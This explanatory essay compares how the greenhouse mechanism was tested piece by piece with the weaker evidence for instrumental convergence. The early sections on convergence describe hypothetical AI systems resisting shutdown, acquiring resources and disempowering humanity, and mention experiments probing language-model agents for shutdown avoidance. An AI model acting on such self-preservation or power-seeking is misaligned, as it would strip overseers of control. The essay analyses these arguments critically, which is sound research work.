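# Testing the greenhouse mechanism part by part, compared with the evidence for instrumental convergence

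## The two arguments and the question that compares them

In the greenhouse mechanism, gases such as carbon dioxide (CO2) and water vapour keep a planet's surface warmer than it would be if infrared radiation could pass straight out to space. Climate scientists use this mechanism to predict that adding CO2 to the air will warm the Earth. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that, for a wide range of final goals, agents will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, above all survival and resources. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals. Some philosophers and AI researchers use the thesis to argue that very capable AI systems could permanently take control of the future away from people.

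People made both arguments before the outcomes they predicted had happened, so anyone who wanted to judge either one had to examine its premises and reasoning. This makes the arguments worth comparing, even though their subjects have almost nothing in common.

### How greenhouse gases warm a planet

Earth absorbs 1.22 × 10¹⁷ joules of sunlight every second. Pierrehumbert (2011), in *Infrared radiation and planetary temperature*, calculates that this would heat the planet to nearly 800,000 K in a billion years if none of the energy escaped (K stands for kelvin, a unit the size of a Celsius degree but counted from absolute zero). Space is close to a vacuum, so energy can leave at a significant rate only as radiation. At Earth's temperatures this radiation is infrared, which has a longer wavelength than visible light.

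Warmer things emit more radiation. For an ideal emitter, the energy leaving each square metre per second is F = σT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. This keeps planets' temperatures stable, because a planet that absorbs more energy than it emits warms up, its emission rises steeply, and the warming stops when the two match.

The formula gives a rough temperature for an Earth whose air lets all infrared through. The planet absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. With that value for F, T is about 255 K, or −18 °C, whereas the actual average at the surface is about 15 °C. The gap is not caused by treating the planet as having a single temperature. Smith (2008), in *Proof of the Atmospheric Greenhouse Effect*, showed that uneven temperatures can only pull the average below the formula's figure, so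 without infrared absorption the surface would be at least 33 K colder than it is.

The missing 33 degrees come from the air. The nitrogen and oxygen that make up most of the atmosphere are transparent to infrared under Earth's conditions, but CO2 and water vapour absorb it strongly at many wavelengths. A molecule that absorbs infrared almost always passes the energy to its neighbours in collisions, which warms the surrounding air. The air also emits infrared, at a rate that depends on its temperature. So at those wavelengths, one layer of air absorbs radiation from the ground and emits its own, the layer above absorbs that, and so on up to a height where the air overhead is too thin to stop the radiation from escaping to space.

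The air at that height is cold because rising air expands and cools. On average, the temperature drops by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, reaching 255 K about five kilometres up. Cold air emits less than the warm ground beneath it, so the planet loses less energy than it would if the ground radiated directly to space. The planet can emit as much energy as it absorbs only if the surface is warmer than sunlight alone would make it.

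When CO2 is added, air that used to be thin enough to let radiation out becomes opaque, and the level from which radiation escapes moves up into colder air. Less energy then leaves than arrives, so the planet warms until the new level emits as much as the old one did. If the escape level rises by 100 metres, for example, the air there is about two-thirds of a degree colder. If temperature keeps falling with height at the same rate, the surface has to end up about two-thirds of a degree warmer to compensate. Nelson (2023), in *Effects of Greenhouse Gases on Earth, Venus, and Mars*, treats this dependence of surface temperature on the height of the outermost infrared-thick layer as a key ingredient that elementary accounts often leave out.

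Pierrehumbert compares the greenhouse effect to insulating a house. The temperature indoors is between that of the furnace flame and that of the air outside, and fibreglass in the walls raises it towards the flame's temperature without the furnace burning more fuel.

RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, divides the greenhouse mechanism into four parts: how radiation depends on temperature, the planet's energy balance, how far light travels before something absorbs it, and how temperature changes with altitude. The list is useful because one can describe and observe each piece of physics without reference to global warming.

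Radiative forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by an outside factor such as added CO2. Which factors count as outside is partly a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* entry points out that human activities could just as well count as part of the climate system, and that scientists usually class them as external because they are easier to model that way. A feedback is a response to warming that increases or reduces the warming. The standard example is water vapour. Warmer air holds more of it, and because it absorbs infrared, the extra vapour adds to the warming. Both definitions follow the glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, though its definition of feedback is more general and covers a disturbance to any climate quantity.

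Joseph Fourier recognised the role of the energy balance in 1827, and in 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation of how much a rise in CO2 would warm the Earth. He estimated 5 to 6 °C for a doubling, which no one has yet observed. Parts of his calculation were flawed, however. Pierrehumbert dates the combination of accurate spectroscopy (the measurement of which wavelengths a gas absorbs) with a fully correct energy balance to the work of Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald in 1967.

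### Why agents with different goals might want the same things

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for almost everyone, because not filing leads to trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about. Someone saving for a boat and someone raising money for a church have different ambitions, but both file. You could predict that a stranger will file without knowing anything about their final goals.

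The example comes from a footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), the paper that gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard statement. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, credits the underlying idea to earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic AI drives". Bostrom wanted a way to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, without knowing its final goals. He thought those goals might be very strange, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. In his view, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot infer that a clever system will also be kind, curious or modest in its wants.

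Such systems could share some goals, such as survival. If a goal lies some way in the future, an agent that is still around then can usually help achieve it. That gives the agent a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own existence. Agents also have a reason to acquire resources, because with good enough technology they can use matter and energy for almost any purpose. Bostrom thinks this can hold even for a goal that sounds easy to satisfy. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing by acquiring resources and no other action does more for its goal, it has no reason to stop.

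It takes several steps to get from this claim to a warning. That some means are *useful for many goals* is a claim about goals and circumstances. It could be true even if no agent ever acted on it, just as filing would keep people out of trouble even if everyone forgot to do it.

The next claim, that these means are *likely to be sought by many agents*, is about behaviour. Bostrom connects usefulness to pursuit through intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. But an agent may recognise that something would help and still not pursue it, because doing so would damage other things it cares about. For this reason Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, insists on distinguishing usefulness from pursuit, and both from pursuit to a catastrophic degree.

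That last addition makes the conclusion dangerous. Most people seek some money and security, and this is not alarming. The worry about AI is that a system would seek control or resources on a scale that leaves no room for human interests. Bostrom takes this seriously because people might threaten the system's plans and are in any case made of matter it could use. A system calculating pi might cooperate with people only until it expects to get more decimals without them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes two further significant premises to get from the claim that AI agents will seek power to the claim that building them carries catastrophic risk. One might think, for instance, that a system with superhuman abilities would probably succeed in getting power, that this would disempower humanity, and that humanity's disempowerment would be a catastrophe in itself.

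### Language-model agents

Bostrom was writing about a machine that did not exist. Researchers can now run experiments, mostly on language-model agents, and much of the recent evidence concerns these agents.

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text until it can produce fitting text of its own. Used as a chatbot, it answers and then waits for the next message. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools and set to carry out tasks over many steps. Typically, the model writes a line that the surrounding software treats as a command, such as to open a file or run code. The software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next command, until the task is finished or something stops it. To repair a faulty program, for example, the agent might read the code, run the tests, change a few lines and run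 the tests again, without a person approving each step.

It is not entirely clear how Bostrom's vocabulary applies to such a system. The instruction it receives resembles a goal, but training has also given it tendencies that are not in the instruction, such as declining certain requests. Thorstad observes that many arguments for instrumental convergence assume that we can model artificial agents well as having goals and optimising for them, and that this may not be obvious. (He sets the difficulty aside and argues on other grounds.) So an experimenter who finds a language-model agent avoiding shutdown still has to work out what goal, if any, the agent was pursuing.

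### The question

Arrhenius predicted a warmer Earth that he could not observe, but people can measure the parts of the modern greenhouse argument without waiting for the planet to heat up. These parts include how strongly CO2 absorbs infrared, how fast air cools with height and how much water vapour warm air takes up. The measurements can also contradict the argument. If CO2 had turned out to be as transparent to infrared as nitrogen is, laboratory measurements alone would have refuted the case for warming from CO2. Some parts were much harder to determine than others, and Pierrehumbert still lists the response of clouds among the less well-known quantities, but a sceptic could at least say which part was in doubt.

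No one has seen an AI system disempower humanity either, and waiting to see whether one does would be a bad way to test the argument from instrumental convergence. Can we instead describe the argument's steps separately, as we can for the greenhouse mechanism, and test them without observing the disaster they are supposed to predict? If so, has anyone done it?

Mathematicians can look for evidence of instrumental convergence by studying whether keeping one's options open is the best policy for most goals an agent could have. Experimenters can put a language-model agent in a situation where avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources would help with its task, and watch what it does. Work of both kinds exists, but researchers dispute how strongly it supports instrumental convergence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines the fear that AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic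 results, concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial additional assumptions and that the empirical argument needs substantially more evidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reports that no one has yet given a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

People also disagree about whether it is fair to hold the AI argument to this standard. Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs a correspondingly strong argument. He also thinks governments should have an equally solid case for giving existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it permanently destroys humanity's prospects) an unprecedented level of attention. Bostrom leans the other way, concluding that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal would leave human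 interests alone. Someone who agrees with him could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to build the machine, and that it is too much to ask for laboratory measurements of a kind of mind no one has built.

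## What it means to test a mechanism part by part

We need to define the standard applied to the greenhouse mechanism before asking whether the AI argument should meet it too. A part-by-part test examines one step of a mechanism without relying on the outcome that the whole mechanism should produce. Philosophers of science have worked on most of the ideas needed to define such a test, usually with examples from biology and climate modelling.

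### Mechanisms and near-decomposability

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is a nerve cell signalling another. The sending cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters too, because the signal would not get across if the cells were too far apart.

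If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. Machamer and colleagues treat an arrow that nobody can explain as a gap in the mechanism, so we can look for weak places before measuring anything by asking what activity each arrow stands for. In the argument for instrumental convergence, one arrow leads from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will do it", and Bostrom explains it by the agent's intelligence.

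The definition's inventors made it for neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether it also fits cognitive or social mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this field have generally not tried to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. This report uses a looser definition, in which a mechanism is a set of parts organised so that together they produce an outcome.

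Even if we can list the parts, we may not be able to study them separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a condition under which we can. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

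Simon calls a system like this *nearly decomposable*. Over a short period, each room behaves almost as if the others were not there. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so we need only one thermometer per room.

In the mathematical version, rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If we put these numbers in a table, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or below some small limit ε. The smaller ε is, the less accuracy we lose by studying one room at a time.

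Simon admits that very few of the systems we could imagine have this property, though he thinks many natural ones do. In one of his examples, most industries have strong links to just a few others, but consumer spending is an exception, with strong links to nearly all of them. *Simon on complexity*, a 2013 blog post, raises a problem that the 1962 paper does not discuss. In a non-linear system, changing two things together can have an effect very different from the sum of changing each alone, which makes it harder to separate one subsystem's influence from another's.

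We can sometimes measure the parts of a mechanism even when they are strongly linked. If the door between two rooms is open, we cannot treat the rooms as separate, but we can still measure how much heat passes through the doorway. We then need a good account of how the rooms affect each other.

### Four conditions

A full part-by-part test of a mechanism has to meet four conditions:

- *Measurable quantity*: each part has a defined quantity that people can measure.
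- *Independent measurement*: they can measure it without observing the final outcome.
- *Combination rule*: an equation or procedure turns the measured values into a prediction for the whole.
- *Transfer*: a value measured under test conditions still holds, or changes in a known way, under the conditions that matter.

Suppose Simon's building has just two rooms, one 10 degrees warmer than the other, and we want to know how quickly the difference will shrink. One measurable quantity is r, the heat in watts that passes through the wall between them for each degree of difference. Saying only that the wall is a good insulator is too vague, because two people could agree on that and still expect very different rates. An engineer can find r by putting a sample of the wall between a warm plate and a cold plate in a laboratory and scaling the result up to the size of the wall. This measurement is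 independent of the outcome because the engineer doesn't need to observe the rooms.

To make a prediction, the engineer also needs to know C, the heat it takes to warm each room by one degree. Heat that leaves the warm room enters the cool one, so the temperature difference shrinks from both sides. If C is the same for both rooms, the difference shrinks at a rate of 2r/C times its current size. This is the combination rule. If r is 6 watts per degree and C is a million joules per degree, the difference halves about every 16 hours. A difference of 10 degrees should fall to 5 degrees after 16 hours and 2.5 degrees after 32. The engineer can work this out before anyone has watched two rooms reach the same temperature.

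The prediction could still be wrong if the laboratory sample was dry and the real wall is damp. An engineer who has measured how dampness changes r can correct for it. But if nobody knows about a hole around a pipe, the prediction will be wrong even though every laboratory figure was right.

Transfer is often harder than this in biology, where researchers test a substance on one species to learn about another. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses an apparent circle in this reasoning. To know that a rat is a good stand-in for a person, it seems we would already have to know how the substance works in people, which would make the rat unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing the mechanisms in the two species only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters.

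One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. In both animals, the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that can damage DNA, but mice are much better at neutralising that compound. So researchers can work out which animal is the better guide to humans by studying how human livers handle the compound, without waiting to see who gets cancer. Humans resemble rats more than mice in how well they neutralise it.

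The four conditions draw on Steel's work on extrapolation, Carl Craver's account of how experimenters show that something is a working part of a mechanism, and Nancy Cartwright's discussion, in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), of what must be true of a cause for us to learn about one setting from an experiment in another. We can judge both the greenhouse mechanism and instrumental convergence by these same conditions. A mechanism can meet only some of them, or meet them for only some of its parts.

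### Fit, agreement and probabilities

Other kinds of evidence can look like part-by-part testing. The most familiar way to test a model is to compare its output with what happened. Lloyd (2010) calls this model fit in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*. For the two rooms, we could record the temperatures for a week and see whether the difference halves every 16 hours. If it does, that supports the model as a whole but doesn't show that each part is right. If the engineer had doubled both r and C by mistake, the prediction would have been the same, because it depends only on their ratio.

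Climate models can also get the right answer for the wrong reasons, especially when modellers have adjusted uncertain values to match the temperature record. One of Lloyd's answers is to test the models against something that nobody used to build them. Her example is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Simulations that included greenhouse gases and other human influences matched the observed changes in this height, while simulations with natural causes alone did not.

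A model's fit with past observations is good evidence, but it depends on observing the changes that the model is supposed to explain. Arrhenius could not have used it in 1896, and neither can anyone trying to predict a disaster before it happens. Past fit can also mislead when conditions change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* points out that a model adjusted to a world with Arctic sea ice might do badly once the ice has gone.

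Choosing a model only by how well it fits familiar conditions can mean choosing one that does worse in new conditions. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, by O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Beucler and colleagues trained three neural networks to imitate part of a climate simulation. They built physical conservation laws into the structure of one network, penalised a second for breaking them, and left the third unconstrained. The third network made the smallest errors in a climate like the one in its training data, but both of the others did better in a climate 4 °C warmer.

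Agreement between models is also evidence. Lloyd reports that 14 climate models, in 58 simulations, all produced warming in the late twentieth century. Such agreement is easy to overrate because models often share assumptions and computer code. If twenty engineers copied a wrong value of r from the same handbook, their predictions for the two rooms would agree despite the error.

Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, explains that if modellers replace an assumption and still get the same result, the result cannot depend on that assumption. This narrows down which assumptions the result does depend on, so evidence for those assumptions counts for more. Without such evidence, agreement between models confirms nothing. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, makes a stronger case for agreement, but her case also requires independent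 evidence for the models' various assumptions.

People who argue about events that have never happened sometimes split their argument into premises, give each a probability, and multiply. With five premises at 80% each (each one assuming that those before it are true), the conclusion gets about 33%. This differs from a part-by-part test, although both combine separate inputs by a rule, because the inputs here are levels of confidence and may not rest on any measurement. Someone can be 80% sure that the wall is a good insulator without having measured it. The exercise can still be useful because it shows which premise most affects the answer, and so where a measurement would help most.

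### Evidence for the parts of climate models

Climate science offers examples of evidence about parts. Lloyd thinks other philosophers have dwelt on the weaknesses of climate models and neglected their strengths, one of which is what she calls independent support for aspects of a model. The US Department of Energy, for example, set up sites on land and at sea to measure water vapour, clouds and radiation. Data from these sites and from satellites confirmed that the models' estimates of water vapour were in the right range. Researchers could find this out without checking any forecast of warming. The result was modest, though, because models can differ from one another and still all be in the right range.

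Lloyd's other main example is clouds. Global models divide the atmosphere into grid cells, and most clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modellers use a *parameterization*, a simplified sub-model that represents the effect of small-scale processes. Specialists use observations to build small models of individual cloud elements, which they then use to develop better parameterizations for the global models. Lloyd counts this as independent support too, and adds that it has improved the global models' performance. But improved performance is evidence of fit, so the cloud example mixes two kinds of support.

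The historian Paul Edwards objects to parameterizations that contain observational data. In his view, physical science normally explains large-scale phenomena as the result of smaller-scale processes, and putting data into the sub-models goes against this. Lloyd replies that evidence can support a parameter even if nobody has derived it from a higher law. Her reply seems right for part-by-part testing in general. An engineer who has measured r can use it without a theory of why the wall conducts heat as it does.

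O'Loughlin and colleagues start instead from a model's successes and failures and work back to its parts. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. *Instrumental* understanding is knowing how well a model performs. *Statistical* understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Component-level* understanding is being able to trace its success or failure to a particular part of the model.

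In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues found that atmospheric models implied the wrong pattern of ocean heat transport, with some heat in the Southern Hemisphere moving towards the equator instead of the pole. They suspected the clouds, because the models were known to differ in how clouds affect radiation. When they replaced the models' figures for this effect with observed ones and recalculated the transport, the heat flowed towards the pole.

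In a more recent case, a version of the Community Earth System Model had too high a climate sensitivity, meaning it warmed too much for a given increase in CO2. Zhu and colleagues discovered the problem when they used it to simulate the last ice age and the simulation became unstable. When researchers put back the older sub-model of fine-scale cloud physics, the instability disappeared, and they found a mistake in the particle concentrations that the newer one used.

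Component-level understanding differs a little from part-by-part testing. It explains how the whole model behaves, so someone has to run the whole model first, and often something has to go wrong in that run. It also concerns the parts of a model, which need not correspond to parts of the world. O'Loughlin and colleagues mention that climate models contain a "coupler", which links the other components and does not represent any climate process. Still, Gleckler and colleagues could make their diagnosis only because someone had measured the radiative effect of clouds separately.

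### Can anyone test a part alone?

An old objection to this approach comes from the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because scientists always have to assume other things to get a prediction out of it. Philosophers call this view *holism*. One of Duhem's examples was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The theory that light is made of particles predicted the opposite, so many people thought the finding refuted it. Duhem replied that it refuted only the combination of the theory and its supporters' assumptions about how the particles interact with matter.

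The laboratory test of the wall also assumes that the thermometers are accurate and that no heat leaks out around the edges of the sample. If r comes out surprisingly high, the engineer could attribute it to inaccurate thermometers or a heat leak rather than to the wall.

But the engineer can check these assumptions. A thermometer should read 0 °C in melting ice, and testing samples of different sizes should show whether heat is leaking at the edges. These checks rely on further assumptions, so Duhem is right that no test is free of them. But none of these checks relies on the assumption that two rooms in a building will reach the same temperature. An independent test, in the sense of the four conditions, can rely on other assumptions but not on the outcome we want to predict.

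It also helps to measure the same thing in ways that rest on different assumptions. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin used 13 methods to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, and as Lloyd recounts, scientists thought this was too great a coincidence unless the methods were detecting something real. A faulty assumption could have spoiled one method, but it is hard to see how different faults could have led all of them to the same number.

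A more specific form of holism concerns climate models. *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (Lenhard and Winsberg, 2010) argues that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to work out how each part of a complex climate model contributes to its results. One reason is "fuzzy modularity", which means that the sub-models affect one another as the simulation runs, so its output is not simply their separate results put together. Modellers also write improvised fixes, or "kludges", to make the current version of the model work, and later parts may come to depend on them. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2018) argues that such practices are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations.

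O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that scientists diagnose errors in climate models all the time. In one case, a model's surface temperatures were too high when it used new data on emissions. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that its cloud components were the main cause.

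O'Loughlin anticipates that a holist could reply that the cloud components caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin points out that this reply would work against any diagnosis, which would make it pointless to look at what scientists had managed to diagnose. Yet Lenhard and Winsberg do appeal to such evidence, and accept that modellers have tracked down some errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that modellers can run the atmosphere, ocean and ice modules separately as well as together, and compare the results.

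Both sides can be partly right. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that climate models have fuzzy modularity and that component-level understanding comes in degrees. Fuzzy modularity is also a bigger problem for some of the four conditions than for others. Measurements of water vapour in the open air don't depend on how modular a climate model's code is. Modularity matters when researchers use a model to combine the measured values, because they have to trust that the model combines them as the real climate does.

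## Measuring absorption, the lapse rate and water vapour

Physicists measured how gases absorb infrared decades before Arrhenius predicted a warmer Earth. The lapse rate, the rate at which air temperature falls with height, depends largely on quantities measurable in a laboratory, and weather balloons measure it every day. How water vapour responds to temperature was harder to test. No laboratory can reproduce an atmosphere with its own winds and clouds, so scientists had to wait for the real one to cool or warm a little and use models to interpret what they saw.

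### Tyndall's tube

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall began passing radiant heat, now called infrared, through gases in a tube. *The Bakerian Lecture* (1861) describes the apparatus he settled on. A copper cube of boiling water stood at one end of a polished brass tube four feet long. At the other end was a thermopile, a device that turns heat into an electric current. He closed the tube with plates of rock salt because even a thin sheet of glass blocks all the radiation from something at 100 °C.

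Some gases absorb so little heat that the needle of Tyndall's meter would barely have moved. So he warmed the other face of the thermopile with a second cube, adjusting the cube until the two sides balanced and the needle stood at zero, where it was most sensitive. When he then let in the gas, any absorption upset the balance and moved the needle.

Oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen, and air without moisture or CO2 each absorbed about 0.33% of the heat. Olefiant gas (now called ethylene) looks as transparent, but it absorbed about 81%. Tyndall was slow to believe this and made several hundred experiments on that gas alone. He also removed the salt plates, in case the gas was fogging them, and the needle still moved.

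Tyndall also varied the amount of gas. He let in ethylene in measures of a fiftieth of a cubic inch, and found that one measure moved the needle 2.2 degrees and ten moved it 22. With much larger amounts, absorption was no longer proportional to the amount of gas, and 20 times as much gas absorbed only two and a half times as much heat. Tyndall inferred that the first gas to enter had already removed many of the rays that ethylene can absorb, leaving fewer for later gas to absorb.

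Tyndall found that water vapour and CO2 absorb infrared too. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), he would have found this sooner if he had known the work of Eunice Newton Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist. Three years earlier she had put a glass tube of CO2 in sunlight, measured how it heated up, and suggested that an atmosphere with more of the gas would have made the Earth warmer. But sunlight contains little of the kind of radiation that the Earth emits, and glass blocks most of that kind, so Tyndall's experiment was a closer test of the greenhouse mechanism.

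His experiments meet the first two of the four conditions for a part-by-part test. The fraction of heat that a gas absorbs can be measured, and he measured it without observing the climate. He had no rule for combining such measurements into a prediction for the planet, and no way to know whether a result from a four-foot tube would hold for many kilometres of air.

### Ångström's mistake

Arrhenius needed to know how much heat CO2 absorbs in the amounts found in the atmosphere. He wrote in 1896 that nobody had yet measured this by experiment and that he could not afford the apparatus, so he worked from Samuel Langley's observations of radiation from the Moon.

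In 1900 another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, published a laboratory result that seemed to refute him. Ångström's assistant, J. Koch, had sent radiation from a source at 100 °C through a 30-centimetre tube of CO2. *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption* (1901), a note in the American *Monthly Weather Review*, reports that the gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation at a pressure of 750 millimetres of mercury. When Koch lowered the pressure to 520 millimetres, which removed nearly a third of the gas, the absorption changed by no more than 0.4% of the original radiation.

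Ångström concluded that CO2 was already absorbing almost all the radiation it could, a condition physicists call *saturation*. If so, adding more would make very little difference. The note warned geologists who had adopted Arrhenius's view that it "evidently fails". Water vapour seemed to weaken Arrhenius's case further, because in the crude spectra of the time it absorbed at the same wavelengths as CO2. In 1951, a standard American reference work quoted by AIP still gave this overlap as the reason for abandoning the theory.

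Koch's measurement was not very accurate. Pierrehumbert, writing as raypierre (2007) on the RealClimate blog, recalculated it from modern data in *Part II*. The absorption should have changed by about 1%, so Koch had overestimated his precision. Koch had also tested too small a range. With CO2 at 300 parts per million, a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere contains as much of the gas as a 2.5-metre tube of pure CO2. Pierrehumbert thinks Koch would probably have found the correct law, even with the instruments of 1900, if he had compared a 10-centimetre tube with a one-metre tube.

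Ångström's use of gas at sea-level pressure doesn't explain his mistake, though people sometimes fault the test for it. Absorption changes in thinner air, which Ångström could not have known, but raypierre calculated that the same amounts of gas at a tenth of the pressure would also have given a change of about 1%.

Ångström's reasoning would have been wrong even if Koch's figures had been perfect. Ångström treated the atmosphere as a single sheet that either lets radiation through or doesn't. *Angstroems Denkfehler*, a German account of the episode, compares this to thinking that a curtain cannot darken a room whose shutter is already down. But the planet loses its heat from the high, thin layers of air. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) explains that extra CO2 raises the level from which heat escapes to space, however opaque the air below.

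In terms of the four conditions, Ångström had a measurable quantity and an independent measurement of it, but he used the wrong combination rule. This error misled most of the experts for half a century. Arrhenius replied with a long paper that made the point about the upper layers, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. The American physicist E. O. Hulburt got roughly the right answer in 1931, but hardly anyone noticed. He complained that researchers were interested in the structure of the absorption bands itself "and not in getting accurate absorption coefficients."

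Pressure and line shape matter for the objection about water vapour. A single molecule absorbs only at certain wavelengths, seen as narrow lines in a spectrum. At sea level, frequent collisions between molecules broaden the lines until many overlap. At low pressure the lines are much narrower, with gaps between them, and those of CO2 do not fall exactly on those of water vapour. There is also very little water vapour high up, whereas CO2 is well mixed throughout the atmosphere. Researchers learned most of this from the 1940s on, when the American military paid for better infrared measurements to help detect enemy aircraft.

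### From spectral lines to watts per square metre

With accurate spectra, physicists could replace Ångström's single sheet with a proper calculation. At any one wavelength, the fraction of radiation that gets through a gas is

t = e^(−ku),

where u is the amount of gas in the way and k is a number that says how strongly the gas absorbs at that wavelength. If ku is 1, about 37% gets through. Doubling the gas cuts this to about 14%, and halving it raises the figure to about 61%.

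The value of k for CO2 varies enormously with wavelength. If u is measured in units of the CO2 in the pre-industrial atmosphere, k is above 1 between about 13.5 and 17 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so the atmosphere was already nearly opaque in that range before industry added any CO2. On either side, k falls gradually, so each addition of CO2 makes a little more of the spectrum opaque, which is why CO2 has a moderate effect. raypierre notes that if k were the same at all wavelengths, doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by about 50 °C.

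A *line-by-line calculation* uses these values to predict how much radiation leaves the planet or reaches the ground. It starts from a database called HITRAN, which records the position and strength of each line, its width, and how it changes with pressure and temperature. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Divide the atmosphere into thin layers, each with its own pressure, temperature and mixture of gases.
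2. At one wavelength, add up the effect of all the lines to find k, and from that the fraction t that gets through each layer.
3. Work out what each layer emits. A gas emits well at the wavelengths where it absorbs well, so the layer gives off a fraction (1 − t) of what an ideal emitter at its temperature would.
4. Carry the radiation from layer to layer, losing some and gaining some each time, until it reaches space or the ground.
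5. Repeat for every wavelength, and add up the results.

Suppose the ground sends up 100 units at some wavelength, and a cold layer lets 60% of it through. If an ideal emitter at the layer's temperature would give off 50 units, the layer emits 40% of that, or 20, and the total going up is 60 + 20 = 80. If more CO2 reduces the share that gets through to half, the layer passes on 50 units and emits 25, so the total falls to 75. To find the effect of a rise in CO2 on the whole spectrum, we run the full calculation twice with different amounts of CO2 and subtract.

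People could not calculate absorption by hand for thousands of spectral lines and many layers of the atmosphere. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that adding CO2 to the upper atmosphere must change the balance of radiation. Gilbert Plass extended the calculation to the whole atmosphere in 1956. According to AIP, his estimate of the warming was too crude to convince scientists, but he had shown that they could not dismiss the greenhouse effect on the basis of spectra.

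The line-by-line method is a combination rule for radiation, and it also deals with part of the transfer problem by correcting for known differences between laboratory gas and real air. For example, CO2 molecules that collide with one another have lines about 30% broader than those that collide with nitrogen and oxygen, so a tube of pure CO2 absorbs slightly more than the same amount of CO2 in air. The full calculation takes too long for global climate models, so they use faster approximations, which add errors of their own.

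### Checking absorption in the open air

Scientists have also looked for the effect of added CO2 in the atmosphere itself. Harries, Brindley and colleagues (2001), in *Increases in greenhouse forcing inferred from the outgoing longwave radiation spectra*, compared the spectrum of infrared leaving the Earth as recorded by an American satellite in 1970 and a Japanese one in 1997. They used clear-sky measurements over the central Pacific from the same three months of each year, and checked the result against a nearly global average.

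In 1997 less radiation was leaving at the edge of the main CO2 band, and radiation had dropped sharply at a wavelength where methane absorbs. Both gases had increased in the meantime. Without using the satellite data, the team calculated the change that these increases should have caused, together with the known changes in ozone, temperature and humidity. The calculated curve closely resembled the observed one. The team could not reproduce the main features of the observed curve without the long-term increases in greenhouse gases.

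After removing the cloudy cases, the team had only 28 spectra from 1970 for the central Pacific. Each spectrum from the older satellite also covered an area 100 kilometres across, compared with 8 for the newer one, so the older spectra probably still contained some ice cloud. The calibration could have been wrong by 0.5 to 0.75 °C. However, such errors mostly vary smoothly across the spectrum, while gases leave sharp marks. The study is therefore better evidence that absorption by CO2 and methane increased than of the size of the increase.

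The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that observations like these do not strictly measure radiative forcing, because the air's temperature and moisture change along with the gases. To isolate the effect of CO2, researchers had to remove the effects of those other changes.

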